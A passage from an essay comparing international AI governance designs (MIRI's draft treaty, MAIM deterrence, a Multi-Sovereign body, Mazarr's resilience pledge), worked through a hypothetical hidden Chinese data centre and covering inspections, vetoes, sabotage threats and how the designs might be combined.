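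A problem arises if Beijing sides with the company, because the Executive Council acts by consensus and China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes against it. A Protective Action needs no prior vote, so China could legally block an inspection but not an attack, and its veto would push the United States towards force. The United States could probably also veto any later finding that its attack had been unjustified. Scher and colleagues would already limit inspections to 20 a year in each country. Letting either power order a few of those without the other's consent would remove much of this problem.

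Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) alone, with no agreement, a suspicious data center in China would not break any rule. The red line depends on what its computers are doing, which a satellite cannot see. Refusing a foreign inspection would be weak evidence that the site had crossed that line, because many innocent companies would also refuse. The United States could warn China, spy on the site and perhaps disrupt it covertly while diplomats asked to visit. If the site then failed, Chinese negotiators would have to assume that an inspection would help the next attack.

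Joint off-switches would do little about hidden chips, because a company that hides its chips is very unlikely to fit them with a switch that a foreign government can use. The United States could instead switch off declared data centres in China until the company let inspectors in. That would probably get Beijing's attention, but it would also punish owners who had complied and make them regret declaring their chips.

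**The Multi-Sovereign strategy.** The organisation could penalise China without force by cutting its access to the organisation's models and computing power in steps. This would work only if China valued what it was losing more than what it hoped to gain from the hidden site. The organisation could also negotiate a settlement, but it could not promise that everyone would respect it. For example, China might agree to admit inspectors from neutral countries and still face an attack from a member that did not believe their report.

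**Resilience.** Under Mazarr's pledge, the United States would not attack. China would not have to declare the building, which might be the kind of hidden spare site that Mazarr recommends. American officials could ask about it, watch it and prepare for whatever it might produce. Frelinger and Mueller would also want defences against any new weapons and time to make a decision. Diplomacy would continue without the threat of attack, but China would have little reason to answer American questions about the site. If the site held an intelligence recursion, the United States would have to break its pledge or let the work continue.

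If the building were in Nevada, each design would require different concessions from the United States, the stronger country. MIRI's draft would allow China to attack the building under the same conditions, and two thirds of the US Senate would have to approve a treaty that said so. MAIM would give China the same freedom without a Senate vote. Mazarr's pledge would be the easiest for the United States to accept, since it would protect the site and require no inspection.

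### Which parts fit together

Mazarr's unconditional promise rules out any threat to attack AI projects, even one made under a treaty, but a conditional promise would not. MIRI's draft could say explicitly that no member will attack a site that has passed inspection, and Mazarr's promise could lapse for a country that hides large clusters. This compromise, which neither side has proposed, would protect declared sites more firmly than MIRI's draft does and undeclared sites less firmly than Mazarr wants.

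Hidden and dispersed data centres conflict with any design that relies on counting chips or being able to disable them. Other protections cause much less trouble, because a country can guard its models against theft, keep backup power at hospitals and prepare for engineered diseases without hiding chips from inspectors. A treaty could therefore include most of Mazarr's programme for society while excluding secret AI sites. AGI Rideout's defences against new weapons could continue alongside a cap on training, even though Frelinger and Mueller do not aim to slow AI down.

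Covert sabotage conflicts with the public explanation that MIRI's draft requires. The target can use that explanation to check whether the attacker is keeping to its stated aims and to learn how to make the attack stop. A government that used deniable sabotage would have to give up both benefits. It could reserve the ability for use against countries outside the treaty, but other members would have to trust that it was not using the same tools on them.

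A state's right to attack on its own judgement also conflicts with an international body's promise to protect states that comply. A treaty could reconcile the two by suspending the right to attack a state for a fixed period after that state passes an inspection. Members might still attack in an emergency, but they would have to break the treaty to do so. The suspension would most help a country with declared sites and good domestic supervision, because inspectors could confirm its compliance quickly.

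RAND's model, like Abraham and colleagues' model, suggests that such arrangements would be hardest to sustain when AGI seems close and little time remains to punish a country that cheats. The only penalties that might still deter cheating then are those that affect a country after AGI arrives, such as losing a share of the benefits. RAND recommends creating these early, while ordinary penalties can still back them up. The Multi-Sovereign strategy already includes something similar, a promise of shared technology. MIRI's draft relies more on halting AI development everywhere, far enough from superintelligence that no last-minute sprint can succeed.

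Governments may not want to choose a complete design yet. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, compares seven basic strategies for superintelligence, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions. Committing to one too early or too late can rule out the others. Chip registers and supervision of domestic AI companies are useful under almost any of these strategies, and a government could begin both without agreeing to a treaty or renouncing sabotage.

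Building secret data centres is much harder to undo than making a threat. A government can withdraw a threat, or add a promise, whenever it likes. But once it has scattered chips across undeclared sites, a rival may never be sure that the government has declared them all.
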